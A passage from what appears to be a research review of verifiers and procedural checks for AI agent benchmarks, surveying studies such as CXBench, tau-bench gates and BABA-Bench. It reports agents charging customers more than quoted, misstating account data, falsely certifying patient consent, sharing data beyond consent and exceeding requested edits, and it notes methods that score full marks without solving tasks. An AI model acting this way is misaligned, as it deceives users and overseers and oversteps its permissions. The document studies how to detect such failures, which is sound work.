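Verifiers that reject every solution also distort the averages, because each one scores 100% on invalid solutions. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote 222 verifiers, and 75 of them rejected everything. Overall, the 222 passed 64.0% of valid solutions and failed 95.0% of invalid ones, which implies that the other 147 passed about 97% of valid solutions and failed about 92% of invalid ones. Most of the model's verifiers therefore worked well, and the low pass rate on valid solutions came mainly from the third that rejected everything.

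This makes the most common fault easy to detect if the pipeline has one trusted solution. In the main results, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers passed the reference solution on 154 of the 222 tasks. Requiring that pass, as several pipelines do, would have removed the other 68 verifiers, and with them nearly a third of the tasks. Most of the lost tasks would probably have been state tasks, where this model's verifiers passed only 31.0% of valid solutions.

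In reinforcement learning, a verifier that rejects every run does limited harm, because when all runs earn 0, they give no training signal. False acceptances matter more, because training then rewards runs that failed the task.

### Why self-tests miss the mistake

The agents could test their verifiers before submitting them, and many did. One banking task, to submit a card application and record a closure reason, shows how this testing can fail. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with an *allowlist*, a list of the tools that a valid run may use. The list omitted a tool for looking up a customer's past disputes, although the tool only reads data and the task permits it. All nine valid solutions in the hidden tests used this tool, so the verifier treated the lookup as an unsupported change to the database and rejected all nine without running them.

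The agent's test solution didn't include the lookup, so it couldn't expose the error. The test solution failed anyway because the agent had used up its allowed runs of the environment. The agent reported that its testing was incomplete and submitted the verifier.

Yin and colleagues found that 16 verifiers, on 12 tasks, were faulty because they enforced conditions that the task didn't impose. For instance, three verifiers for a shop identified office items with a list of keywords that left out "headphones", so they miscounted the items in a valid order. For eight of the 16 verifiers, the agent never saw a valid solution pass in full.

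For the other eight, the self-tests used only solutions that met the unnecessary condition. One of these tasks was to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The task's verifier banned changes to any file with a certain name, although the correct fix changed a file with that name. The agent's test fix changed a different file, so it passed. More tests on that second file wouldn't have helped, and neither would testing bad solutions, because a bad solution can fail for the wrong reason. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

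More reasoning didn't help much either. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort raised its score by 0.5 in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 in another. In the first harness, the agent used up its 20 runs of the environment on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it reached this limit before writing any of the verifier.

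A model can write a more reliable verifier by carrying out the task itself. In a task about exchanging earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code made the exchange and saved the resulting state for comparison. Its verifier judged all 17 test cases correctly. In the common harness, the same model wrote a verifier that depended on replaying an exchange the model had never carried out, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions.

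Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition to the instruction, the tool descriptions or the environment's rules, and then testing a solution that differs in a way the task permits. At the return desk, that would mean testing run D, which reads the order twice, as well as run A. They haven't measured how much this would improve verifiers.

### Human-written verifiers have faults too

VerifierBench takes its correct verdicts from the source benchmarks' own verifiers, so Yin and colleagues first had to check those. Their audit has six parts:

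1. **Replay:** run the source verifier on every test case and compare its verdict with the intended one.
2. **Repeatability:** run it again from the same starting state and require the same verdict.
3. **Provenance:** link each verdict to the exact test case and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. **Consistent labels:** make sure that no two cases in a task give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
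5. **Trivial baselines:** make sure that the test cases would expose a verifier that passes everything, one that fails everything and one that passes only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing:** deliberately break one check in the source verifier and require at least one test case to receive a different verdict. The test cases for the tasks they kept caught all 1,410 such changes.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the source material, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. One of the other two treated a browser that failed to start as a successful check, and the other gave different verdicts on the same solution. The remaining eight were five tool-call tasks whose answer keys conflicted with the rules on default arguments and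 three code tasks that misread test reports.

Earlier reviews found similar faults. *Veritas* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A later check of the 500 tasks chosen after that screening still found 26 whose tests accepted wrong answers.

Passing all six parts of the audit doesn't prove that a verifier is correct. If the verifier and the test cases are based on the same misreading of the instruction, their verdicts can agree even when both are wrong.

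### A verifier that runs can still be wrong

The simplest filter asks only whether the verifier runs. The desktop-task pipeline in *SCALECUA* goes further. One model writes the task and its verifier, another reviews them, and a third tries the task in a live desktop. With all its filters, 94.5% of the generated verifiers were *executable*. Removing one component at a time lowered this figure:

| Component removed | Executable verifiers |
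|---|---|
| None | 94.5% |
| Rule validator | 86.2% |
| Repair agent | 78.1% |
| Model judge | 62.3% |

These figures measure how often the code runs. They don't measure how often its verdicts are correct, because a verifier that always returned "pass" would still count as executable.

In a separate audit of correctness, human experts examined 160 runs, ten for each application, and agreed with the generated verifier on 82.5% of them. The verifiers wrongly failed 17 of the 117 runs that the experts judged valid (15%) and wrongly passed 11 of the 43 that the experts judged invalid (26%). If these verdicts had been used as rewards in reinforcement learning, about one in ten rewarded runs (11 of 111) would have been invalid. On everyday desktop software, the verifiers passed half of the invalid runs, though there were only 18 such runs.

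False acceptances are the main fault here, rather than false rejections as in VerifierBench. One possible reason is that the filters had already removed many verifiers that reject everything, and such verifiers never accept an invalid solution. The tasks and invalid solutions also differ, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, false acceptances also became the main fault when Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks whose example solution passed.

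### Checking that an untouched workspace fails

*ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for verifiers that are too lax. Its pipeline generates office-style tasks on local files, such as merging sales tables into a report. It sets up the input files and runs the verifier before any agent has touched them. If the verifier awards more than a trivial score, the pipeline discards it. At the return desk, the equivalent test would require the verifier to report failure while order 17 is still waiting for its return.

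This test would have caught the tasks in τ-bench's airline section that an agent could pass by doing nothing. But a verifier that rejects everything also passes the test, so Bai and colleagues have a model judge check for missing requirements and for conditions stricter than the task. People rated the quality of verification in 50 of the finished tasks at an average of 3.92 out of 5. The rating covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the untouched-workspace test contributed.

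### Requiring different judges to agree

*Agent World Model in the Wild* combines the untouched-workspace test with four others. Its pipeline builds simulated personal computers with websites, online services and local files. Six agents attempt each task, three of them with hints, and the pipeline accepts the task only if it passes five gates:

- **Agreement:** the generated verifier, a model judge that reads the trace and a second judge that inspects the computer itself must give the same verdict on all six runs.
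- **Untouched state:** the verifier must fail when no agent has acted.
- **Solvability:** at least one run must pass.
- **Difficulty:** at least one of the three runs without hints must fail.
- **Stability:** when the pipeline tells the inspecting judge that the opposite verdict is correct, the judge must investigate again and keep its original verdict.

When a task fails a gate, the pipeline sends the evidence back to the model that wrote the task, for up to two rounds of revision. The solvability gate removes verifiers that reject everything, and the untouched-state gate removes those that pass everything. The agreement gate can also catch errors on individual runs.

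To test the finished verifiers, the researchers compared them with three model judges on 100 runs. The verifiers matched the majority verdict on 95% of the runs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.90. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both sides pass about half the runs, p_e is 0.5, and 95% agreement gives κ = 0.45/0.5 = 0.90.

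The comparison somewhat favours the verifiers because one of the three judges used GLM-5.2, which also wrote the verifiers and served as the inspecting judge during generation. The other two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each agreed with the verifiers on 92% of runs, about as often as they agreed with each other (89%). Without human verdicts, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the verifiers and judges all shared.

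The researchers also removed one gate at a time, generated new training data and trained a small model on it. The table shows the model's average success rate across three outside benchmarks and a set of held-out generated tasks, followed by its success rate on the generated tasks alone.

| Training data | Average | Held-out generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| All five gates | 31.9% | 21.6% |
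| Without solvability | 29.3% | 15.9% |
| Without stability | 27.9% | 13.6% |
| Without difficulty | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| Without untouched state | 24.1% | 3.1% |
| Without agreement | 22.6% | 3.8% |

Removing the agreement gate or the untouched-state gate eliminated most of the benefit of training. This is good evidence that unreliable verifiers spoil training data, although results on individual benchmarks vary. On one, the model scored higher without the stability gate (24.1%) than with all five gates (17.2%).

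### Fixing the criteria before seeing a solution

A model that writes a verifier from a worked solution may treat a detail of that solution as a requirement. *WorkRover* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by fixing the criteria first. Its pipeline generates office tasks involving files and applications. An independent agent carries out each task, and the state it leaves becomes the *reference state*. The pipeline writes an *evaluation contract* before reading that state, using only the instruction and what the agent can see in the workspace. The contract lists the required outcomes, the permitted changes, the data that must not change and the evidence the verifier may use.

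Suppose the agent at the return desk also added a friendly note to order 17. A verifier written from the final database might require the note, but a contract written beforehand would require only the return and the $40 credit to the original card. A run without the note could then pass.

The pipeline then checks that the verifier fails the starting state and solutions that break the contract, and that it passes the reference state and valid alternatives that other agents reached independently. Next, the pipeline freezes the verifier and gives it one final test. If the verifier fails, the pipeline rejects the task without feedback, so nobody can tune the verifier to that test. The verifier can also return "invalid" when the environment breaks down, so that the agent isn't blamed for the fault.

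Some faults appear only when agents attempt the tasks. The cause may be the verifier, the instruction, the files or the software that runs the task, and a change to one may require a change to another. The pipeline prepares at most one repair for each component and tries the combinations, of which there are at most 16. It chooses the smallest combination that fixes the fault without causing new faults. The contract stays fixed during repair, so the pipeline can't fix a verifier by lowering the standard.

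He and colleagues compared this method with applying every proposed repair. The method safely fixed 73.0% of naturally occurring faults, compared with 64.0% when every repair was applied, and caused problems in related tasks in 0.7% of cases, compared with 7.0%. In another comparison, regenerating everything changed the task's meaning in 14.3% of cases, while the combination method did so in 1.3%.

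They also ran the whole pipeline with and without repair on the same 10,000 task ideas. Repair raised the share of valid verifiers from 70.0% to 87.0% and the share of accepted tasks from 49.8% to 74.8%. These gains come from the repair process as a whole, so they don't show how much the contract itself contributed.

### Telling the model what the verifier will see

*Veritas* tries to prevent errors while the model is writing the verifier. It adds three things to an existing harness called OpenCode:

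- An *evidence header* lists exactly what the verifier will receive, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. Every check must rest on this evidence. If a comparison of the two databases can settle a question, it overrides anything the agent said. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the model must declare it unchecked rather than invent a test for it.
- A *requirement library* holds 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law, banking and airline operations. The model looks up rules that may apply but that the task leaves unstated. The paper's example is a refund, which also requires a confirmation beforehand and a report afterwards.
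- Nine *authoring principles* tell the model, for instance, to judge outcomes rather than details the task leaves open, and to make each check as loose as it can be while still catching wrong solutions.

The researchers removed tasks with faulty official verifiers, then compared the generated verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. Every harness used GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ and counted a missing verdict as an error.

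| Benchmark | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The comparison with OpenCode alone best isolates the effect of the additions. The researchers developed the system on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so the last two rows are the fairer test. The gains there are smaller than on τ²-bench but still clear. The library could have helped only on τ²-bench, because the system uses it only when the verifier has access to the trace. Its 77 airline rules come from other τ²-bench tasks, so it might help less with another airline's policy.

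Agreement with official verdicts is also a poor measure of procedure checks. If the library led a model to fail a run in which the agent issued a refund without confirmation, and the official verifier passed that run, the model's better verdict would count as an error.

### Hardening verifiers against stronger agents

A verifier's error rate depends on the runs it judges. Checks that catch a weak agent's ordinary mistakes may not stop a stronger agent that finds a way to pass without doing the task. *Veritas* cites an audit in which a method that solved no tasks scored 100% on three well-known software and command-line benchmarks, all with human-written verifiers.

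In VerifierBench, verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra accepted 7.4% of attacks overall and 17.1% on tool-call tasks, where those written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 31.1%. A low acceptance rate for attacks can mislead, because a verifier may also reject valid solutions. On state tasks, verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions.

*Hardening* means searching for invalid runs that a verifier passes, tightening the verifier and repeating the search. He and colleagues point to earlier work that does this with adversarial test cases and also checks that legitimate solutions still pass. That check is essential because every new condition can exclude a valid alternative, as the allowlist did in the banking task. The search also has to continue as agents improve, because a verifier that rejects all of one agent's invalid runs may still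 pass a later agent's.

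## What does an outcome check miss, and how often?

At the return desk, run A follows the policy and run B refunds the card without asking for confirmation. If both runs end with the same final state s_T and final answer y, an outcome verifier must pass both or fail both. Either result is wrong for one of the runs under the policy, no matter how well the verifier is coded.

The same reasoning sets a lower limit on the error rate. Write z for the pair (s_T, y), P(z) for the share of runs that end in z, and q_z for the share of those runs that followed the procedure. A verifier that passes z is wrong about a share 1 − q_z of the runs that end there, and one that fails z is wrong about a share q_z. The best possible outcome verifier therefore has an error rate of

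E_min = Σ_z P(z) · min(q_z, 1 − q_z).

Suppose 100 runs end with order 17 returned, $40 refunded to the card and the same closing message, and the customer said yes in 80 of them. Passing them all gives 20 false passes, and failing them all discards 80 good runs. If the customer said yes in only 20, failing all 100 would produce fewer errors than passing them, but the verifier would be useless because it would reject every completed return.

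### Blind checks and weak checks

The environment's design determines which violations can reach the final state. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the booking software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, so an agent can't complete that violation. The software doesn't enforce the baggage allowance, because the agent enters how many bags to charge for. But a wrong number stays in the booking, and the comparison with the expected database catches it. Neither the software nor the comparison can verify the customer's consent, which exists only in the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this gap.

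A weak outcome check is a different fault. The generated function that accepted any modified order, even one with the wrong water bottle, had access to the evidence but didn't check it, and one more line of code would have fixed the function. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, likewise separate passes caused by a weak verifier from passes an agent gained by a forbidden route, because the two need different repairs.

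A developer can sometimes turn the first problem into the second by making the environment record more, such as each customer's consent. That record has to come from the customer's side, because the agent could write a note claiming consent that the customer never gave.

### Five kinds of miss

Published traces contain several kinds of violation that leave the expected result intact. In the first kind, the agent acts without the consent or disclosure that the policy requires. Cao and colleagues describe an airline run in which Mistral-Large-3 quoted $69 for an upgrade from basic economy to economy. The customer agreed, and the agent then charged $209 to their gift card. The run earned the full reward because an agent that quoted $209 and got the customer's consent would have left the same booking and charge.

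An agent can also skip a check and happen to be right. In an insurance run from Yu and colleagues' CXBench benchmark, the agent filed a correct request for a total-loss review, which the customer had confirmed, but it never checked whether the person reporting the loss was authorized to do so.

Outcome checks also miss statements that the data don't support. In another airline run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed the membership as "regular", but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The outcome check required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged.

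A check of the final state also misses forbidden actions that the agent later undoes. If the return-desk agent marked order 18 as returned by mistake and then restored it, the database would look untouched, even though the shop might have emailed the wrong customer in between. Cao and colleagues report a milder case, in which GPT-5 transferred an airline customer who had explicitly refused a transfer. The customer protested and the conversation continued, but the transfer did not affect the score.

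The task in that last case also produced a success by luck. The customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel or change, so the database should stay unchanged. Mistral-Large-3 agreed to cancel the ticket and promised a $100 travel certificate, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could do either. The database was therefore unchanged, and the run earned full marks even though the agent never refused the request.

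GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the same ticket and offered a new booking instead, which the policy permits. That run also passed, but only because the simulated customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message. With one more turn, GPT-5 would have made the booking, changed the database and lost the reward. The outcome check would have failed this valid alternative, even though it passed the earlier run in which the agent was going to break the policy.

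### Regulated customer service

CXBench measures false passes in six fields with legal rules about how to treat customers: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Each field has 20 tasks. Yu and colleagues drew 53 requirements from American regulations, used institutions' own workflows to decide how each should apply, and attached the relevant requirements to each task.

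In one banking task, a cash machine pays out $60 but the bank debits $100, and the customer reports the error in conversation. The bank requires customers to confirm such reports in writing, so a federal rule, Regulation E, obliges it to tell the customer this and give the address when the customer makes the report. An agent that files the dispute correctly but never mentions the written confirmation passes the outcome check. The benchmark also checks whether the agent gave the notice before asking the customer to approve the draft dispute. Yu and colleagues chose that checkpoint because a program can observe it, not because the regulation sets it as a deadline.

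The agent drafts each request, and the benchmark's software submits the draft only after the simulated customer confirms it. The software therefore already prevents the most obvious violation, which is submitting a request the customer never approved.

Seven models attempted each task once, giving 840 runs. Of these, 582 passed the outcome check, but only 116 of those also passed the procedure check. The other 466 were false passes, making up 80.1% of the outcome passes and 55.5% of all runs.

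| Model | Outcome passes (of 120) | Passed both checks | False passes | False passes as a share of outcome passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 93 | 26 | 67 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 25 | 52 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74 | 18 | 56 | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 85 | 18 | 67 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93 | 16 | 77 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 85 | 10 | 75 | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 3 | 72 | 96% |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tie on the outcome check, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks on ten more tasks. GPT-5.4 ranks fifth by outcome alone and second when the procedure is also checked. Each model ran each task only once, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Only 6 of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly in how often they passed both checks.

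The share of outcome passes that were false depended on the field of work at least as much as on the model. In telecommunications, 57 of 94 outcome passes were false (61%), while in government benefits 112 of 118 were (95%). Banking had the highest outcome pass rate, with 132 passes in 140 runs, but only 8 of those passes also followed the procedure.

### How far to trust the CXBench verdicts

To determine whether a CXBench run followed the procedure, a program checks fixed rules, such as the order of two steps, and a model judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) checks a list of requirements that depend on wording. A run fails if either finds even a minor violation.

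Of the 466 false passes, 329 failed only the judge's checklist, 38 failed only the fixed rules and 99 failed both. Without the model judge, the fixed rules alone would still have failed 137 runs, which is 24% of those that passed the outcome check.

Even that figure depends on how Yu and colleagues wrote the rules. One rule, which comes from an institution's workflow and not from the regulations, requires an insurance agent to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority. The agent broke this rule in 47 of the false passes. Without it, Qwen3.6 Plus would have passed both checks on 24 tasks instead of 18.

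On the 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini that a human expert also labelled, the judge passed 33 and the expert passed 27, so the judge was too lenient on balance. It wrongly passed 11% of the non-compliant runs (10 of 93) and wrongly failed 15% of the compliant ones (4 of 27). At these error rates, the judge would undercount violations when fewer than about 42% of runs comply, as here, and overcount them when more do.

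CXBench's outcome passes lie well below that point. The judge passed 154 of the 582. If its error rates were the same there, the number n of runs that really met its checklist would satisfy

154 = (23/27) · n + (10/93) · (582 − n),

which gives n ≈ 123. About 459 outcome passes would then have broken something on the checklist, compared with the 428 that the judge failed. The correction is only a rough guide, since the 120 runs all came from one agent and had helped to refine the judge. But it does suggest that the judge's mistakes are not what makes the false-pass rate so high.

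Yu and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, judge 720 of the runs again. The share that passed both checks rose from 13.9% to 14.7%, and no model overtook another that had been strictly ahead. Both judges could make the same mistake, so this tests the verdicts' stability more than their accuracy. A false pass also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, because software engineers turned the regulations into checks and no lawyer certified them.

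### A procedural gate on an existing benchmark

CXBench's tasks came with procedural requirements built in. Cao and colleagues instead took an existing benchmark, τ-bench, and looked again at runs that its outcome check had passed. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task, and then applied a gate:

U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf.

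U is 1 if the run earned τ-bench's reward. Each of the other factors is 1 only if the whole run is free of one kind of fault:

- I_pc: the agent's actions obeyed the policy;
- I_pf: its statements about the policy were true;
- I_ec: it did what it claimed to have done;
- I_df: the data it reported matched the tool results;
- I_intent: it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- I_qf: it answered the customer's direct questions or explained why not.

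The gate multiplies the factors, so a single 0 turns a success into a failure. The last column below shows the share of successes that the gate removed.

| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
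| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking by outcome but below it after the gate. The gate lowered reliability more than the average success rate. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but all four attempts passed the gate on only 24%, the highest such rate for any model in either domain.

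The most common airline fault also differed by model. GPT-5 most often took actions that the policy didn't allow, Kimi-K2-Thinking made false statements about the policy, and Mistral-Large-3 made false statements about data. Together, the two kinds of false statement made up more than half of each model's faults for Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A narrower definition of a procedural breach might treat many of these as bad answers instead, which would lower the rates most for those two models.

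GPT-5 judged all the semantic factors, including those for its own runs. The researchers then read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed 124 (95%), which is good evidence that it rarely flagged a success wrongly. Nobody reread the successes it had cleared, so this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The check also couldn't have revealed whether GPT-5 was lenient with its own runs, which had the lowest rates.

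The simulator also partly caused a few of the flagged cases. In four of Mistral-Large-3's cases, for example, the agent never carried out a promised action because the simulated customer had already ended the conversation.

### Checking permission and evidence at every step

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. Each comes from a real case with the identifying details removed. Professional patient advocates specified the required outcomes and the forbidden actions, and the benchmark doesn't use model judges.

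A program checks each action when the agent takes it. The agent must already have the necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records. Each fact it uses must agree with a source it has consulted, and the action must not be on the case's list of prohibited actions.

Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs in all. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). Of the runs that broke a rule, 164 lacked a permission, 126 used something without evidence and 88 included a prohibited action, with some runs in more than one group.

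In one case, a patient wants a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. Claude Opus 5 asked the patient for permission to contact the primary care office, and the patient agreed. The agent then ticked a box on the consent form certifying that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to revoke it, although it had discussed neither with the patient. Later it booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and insurance number, and cited a consent that covered only the primary care office. Across all models, 16 runs reached every outcome in this case, and all 16 included the false certification.

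Runs that reached the required outcomes but broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for valid runs. When Vasudevan and colleagues paired valid and invalid runs by the same model on the same case, the invalid run was shorter in only a third of the pairs. These traces don't support the idea that agents break rules to save effort.

The violations were mostly systematic rather than random. Among pairs of model and case with a permission failure in at least one of the three attempts, 68% had one in at least two. Many agents had read the benchmark's guide to consent, but within each model, 29% of the runs that opened it still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of those that didn't. Repeating a task and averaging the outcome scores won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time.

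Among runs that passed the outcome check, the share that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 24% on the middle group and 45% on the hardest. Part of this rise comes from how Vasudevan and colleagues define difficulty. Their score counts, among other things, the permissions the agent lacks at the start, so the agent usually has more chances to break a rule in a harder case.

Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in 82% of its runs, but 36% of those runs broke a rule. GPT-5.6 Terra reached every outcome in 54% of its runs, and 14% of those broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 still had slightly more fully valid runs (53% of all its runs, compared with 46%), and its higher violation rate is partly because it finished more cases. A developer choosing between them would have to weigh a few more valid runs against almost four times as many false passes, meaning runs that reached every outcome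 but broke a rule.

A fixed program makes the verdicts repeatable, but a language model first translates each of the agent's requests into one of the operations that the program recognises. Vasudevan and colleagues haven't measured how often the model makes mistakes on the evaluated runs. They also left out 134 rules of conduct that would have required someone to interpret the conversation, so the 28% counts only violations that a program could check for.

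### Coding agents

Software tasks seldom require consulting a customer or following a regulation, so studies of coding agents mostly measure how orderly the work was. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 cases from three coding benchmarks and compared 11 combinations of model and harness. Its 11 types of defect include repeating a step needlessly, never using the result of a step, and keeping outdated material in the model's context.

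The reported rate of "fragile success" ranges from 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 20.2% for Qwen3 Coder Plus in OpenCode. The main text gives no formula for the term, so the figures are more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how common the problem is.

Two people labelled each case independently. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) ranged from 0.77 for repeated steps down to 0.47 for tools that a model struggles to find and use. A program can also find repetition in a trace much more easily than it can judge whether a workflow made sense. The automatic detectors were right 86% of the time when they flagged a repeated step, but only 55% of the time when they flagged a hard-to-use tool.

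Taking the process into account hardly changed the ranking of the 11 systems; only the fifth and sixth swapped places. That contrasts with CXBench and τ-bench. One reason may be that wasted steps tend to accompany failure, since the longest and least productive traces were also the most likely to miss the goal. Failing to read out a legal notice doesn't affect the outcome in this way, so a model can do it constantly and still rank first.

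Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's fix passed the tests. They called 122 of them (10.7%) "lucky passes" that involved blind retries, fixes that broke something else, or no attempt to verify the result. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

To avoid penalising valid alternatives, the researchers merged several passing runs of each task into one map of acceptable routes and scored every other run against it. A passing run counts as lucky if it scores below 47 out of 100. They took this cutoff from a pilot study, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones on a related score. A different cutoff would change the 10.7% figure. The map can also include a bad habit that most of the passing runs share.

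In most of these cases, the agent broke no rule. Run D at the return desk is a valid alternative, though a study of efficiency could count its second reading of the order as a defect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes behavior closer to a false pass. It tests whether coding agents stay within the limits a user would expect, and finds that they often edit code before reading what the code depends on and change more than the user asked for.

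### Why the rates can't be pooled

The studies report rates from about 11% to 80%, and an average of them would describe nothing in particular.

| Study | Rate reported | What counts against a run | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 80% | Any breach of a regulatory or workflow requirement | Fixed rules and a model judge |
| Cao and colleagues | 27–78%, by model and domain | Forbidden actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions | A model judge |
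| Vasudevan and colleagues | 28% | Missing permission or evidence, prohibited actions | A program |
| He, Jia and colleagues | 11–20%, by system | Wasteful or poorly organised work | Calibrated detectors |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 11% | Wasteful or disorderly work | A score with a cutoff |

The number of requirements alone can account for a large difference. Suppose that an agent breaks each of m requirements with probability f, independently of the others. A gate that allows no violations then rejects a share

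1 − (1 − f)^m

of its runs. With f = 5%, that is 26% for six requirements and 64% for twenty, although the agent is equally careful in both cases. Real violations are not independent, but the effect is visible in practice. When GPT-5.4 submitted requests itself in a CXBench experiment, the share of runs passing both checks was 0.8% under the full set of requirements and 18.3% once Yu and colleagues dropped those about who submits and how.

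The severity of violations matters as much as their number. The gate in τ-bench gives the same 0 to an agent that charges $209 after agreeing on $69 and to one that misstates a rule that never affects the booking. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk. Sharma and colleagues found a violation in 48 of 58 runs with full reward (83%), but they count some as minor as sending a message and a tool call together. Neither the 83% nor the 80% figure measures how often a shop's customers would be harmed.

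Errors by the judge distort low rates more than high ones. If a share v of the outcome passes followed the procedure, and the judge fails compliant runs with probability a and violating runs with probability b, the reported rate is

R = v · a + (1 − v) · b.

For the CXBench judge, a is 0.15 and b is 0.89 on its development runs. A judge with these figures would report a false-pass rate of about 15% for an agent that never broke a rule. It would report 80% only if most of the runs contained violations as defined by its checklist. A reported rate of 10% or 15% from a model judge therefore means little until someone has measured how often the judge fails compliant runs.

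The choice of models and tasks accounts for much of the remaining variation. On the same airline tasks, with the same judge, the gate removed 27% of one model's successes and 78% of another's. The tasks are also not a sample of ordinary work. Yu and colleagues generated theirs from the rules they wanted to test, so every run included at least one rule the agent could forget.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, because the rules, tasks and judge stay the same. A developer who wants the violation rate for a particular agent has to sample the runs that passed the outcome check, compare them with the agent's policy, and count serious violations separately from trivial ones.

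## How can a required procedure be written so that a program can check it?

Shops write their policies for people, so someone must restate a policy as conditions on the trace before a program can check it. The trace is a list of *events* e_1, …, e_n, each a tool call with its result or a message from the agent or the customer. The same action can take several forms. An agent may read a file with a shell command, with a dedicated tool or as part of a larger request, so the checker in *VIGIL* (2026) first converts all of these to one type of event.

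### Six kinds of rule

Many requirements are combinations of a few simple rules. The table applies each rule to the return desk, with t and u as positions in the list of events.

| Rule | At the return desk | Condition on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A step must occur | The agent issues a refund | Some e_t is a refund |
| A before B | Authentication comes before the refund | If e_t is a refund, some e_u with u < t is an authentication |
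| Never C | No refund goes to a gift card | No e_t is a gift-card refund |
| B only if D held | The agent refunds only delivered orders | If e_t is a refund, the order's status just before t is "delivered" |
| An argument must come from data already read | The amount comes from the order record | If e_t refunds the amount x, some tool result before t contains x |
| At most once | The agent doesn't pay twice | The number of refunds is 0 or 1 |

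These conditions leave gaps when taken literally. Under the rule "a yes before a refund", for example, a single yes permits any number of refunds. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, therefore accepts each confirmation only once, so an agent that retries a failed change must ask again. Its rules take facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

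The rule also doesn't check which order the yes was for. The policy language in *Sapien* (2026) can store a value from one event and compare it with one from a later event, so that a yes about order 17 doesn't permit a refund for order 18.

The designer must also decide whether failed calls count. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) counts a forbidden action if the agent attempts it, even if the software blocks it, but counts a required action only if it succeeds.

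The rule about arguments can accept a wrong value, because the $40 might be the price of a different order. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents questions about software projects and checked whether every file path, identifier and number in an answer had appeared in a tool result. This check accepted 20.9% of the answers, while a model judge that checked whether the trace supported every claim accepted only 6.4%.

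### From a rule to a state machine

*Temporal logic* is a compact notation for rules about order. Computer scientists first used it for programs that run forever. An agent's run ends, so Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for finite traces. It adds four operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- F p: p happens now or later;
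- G p: p holds from now to the end;
- X p: p holds at the next event;
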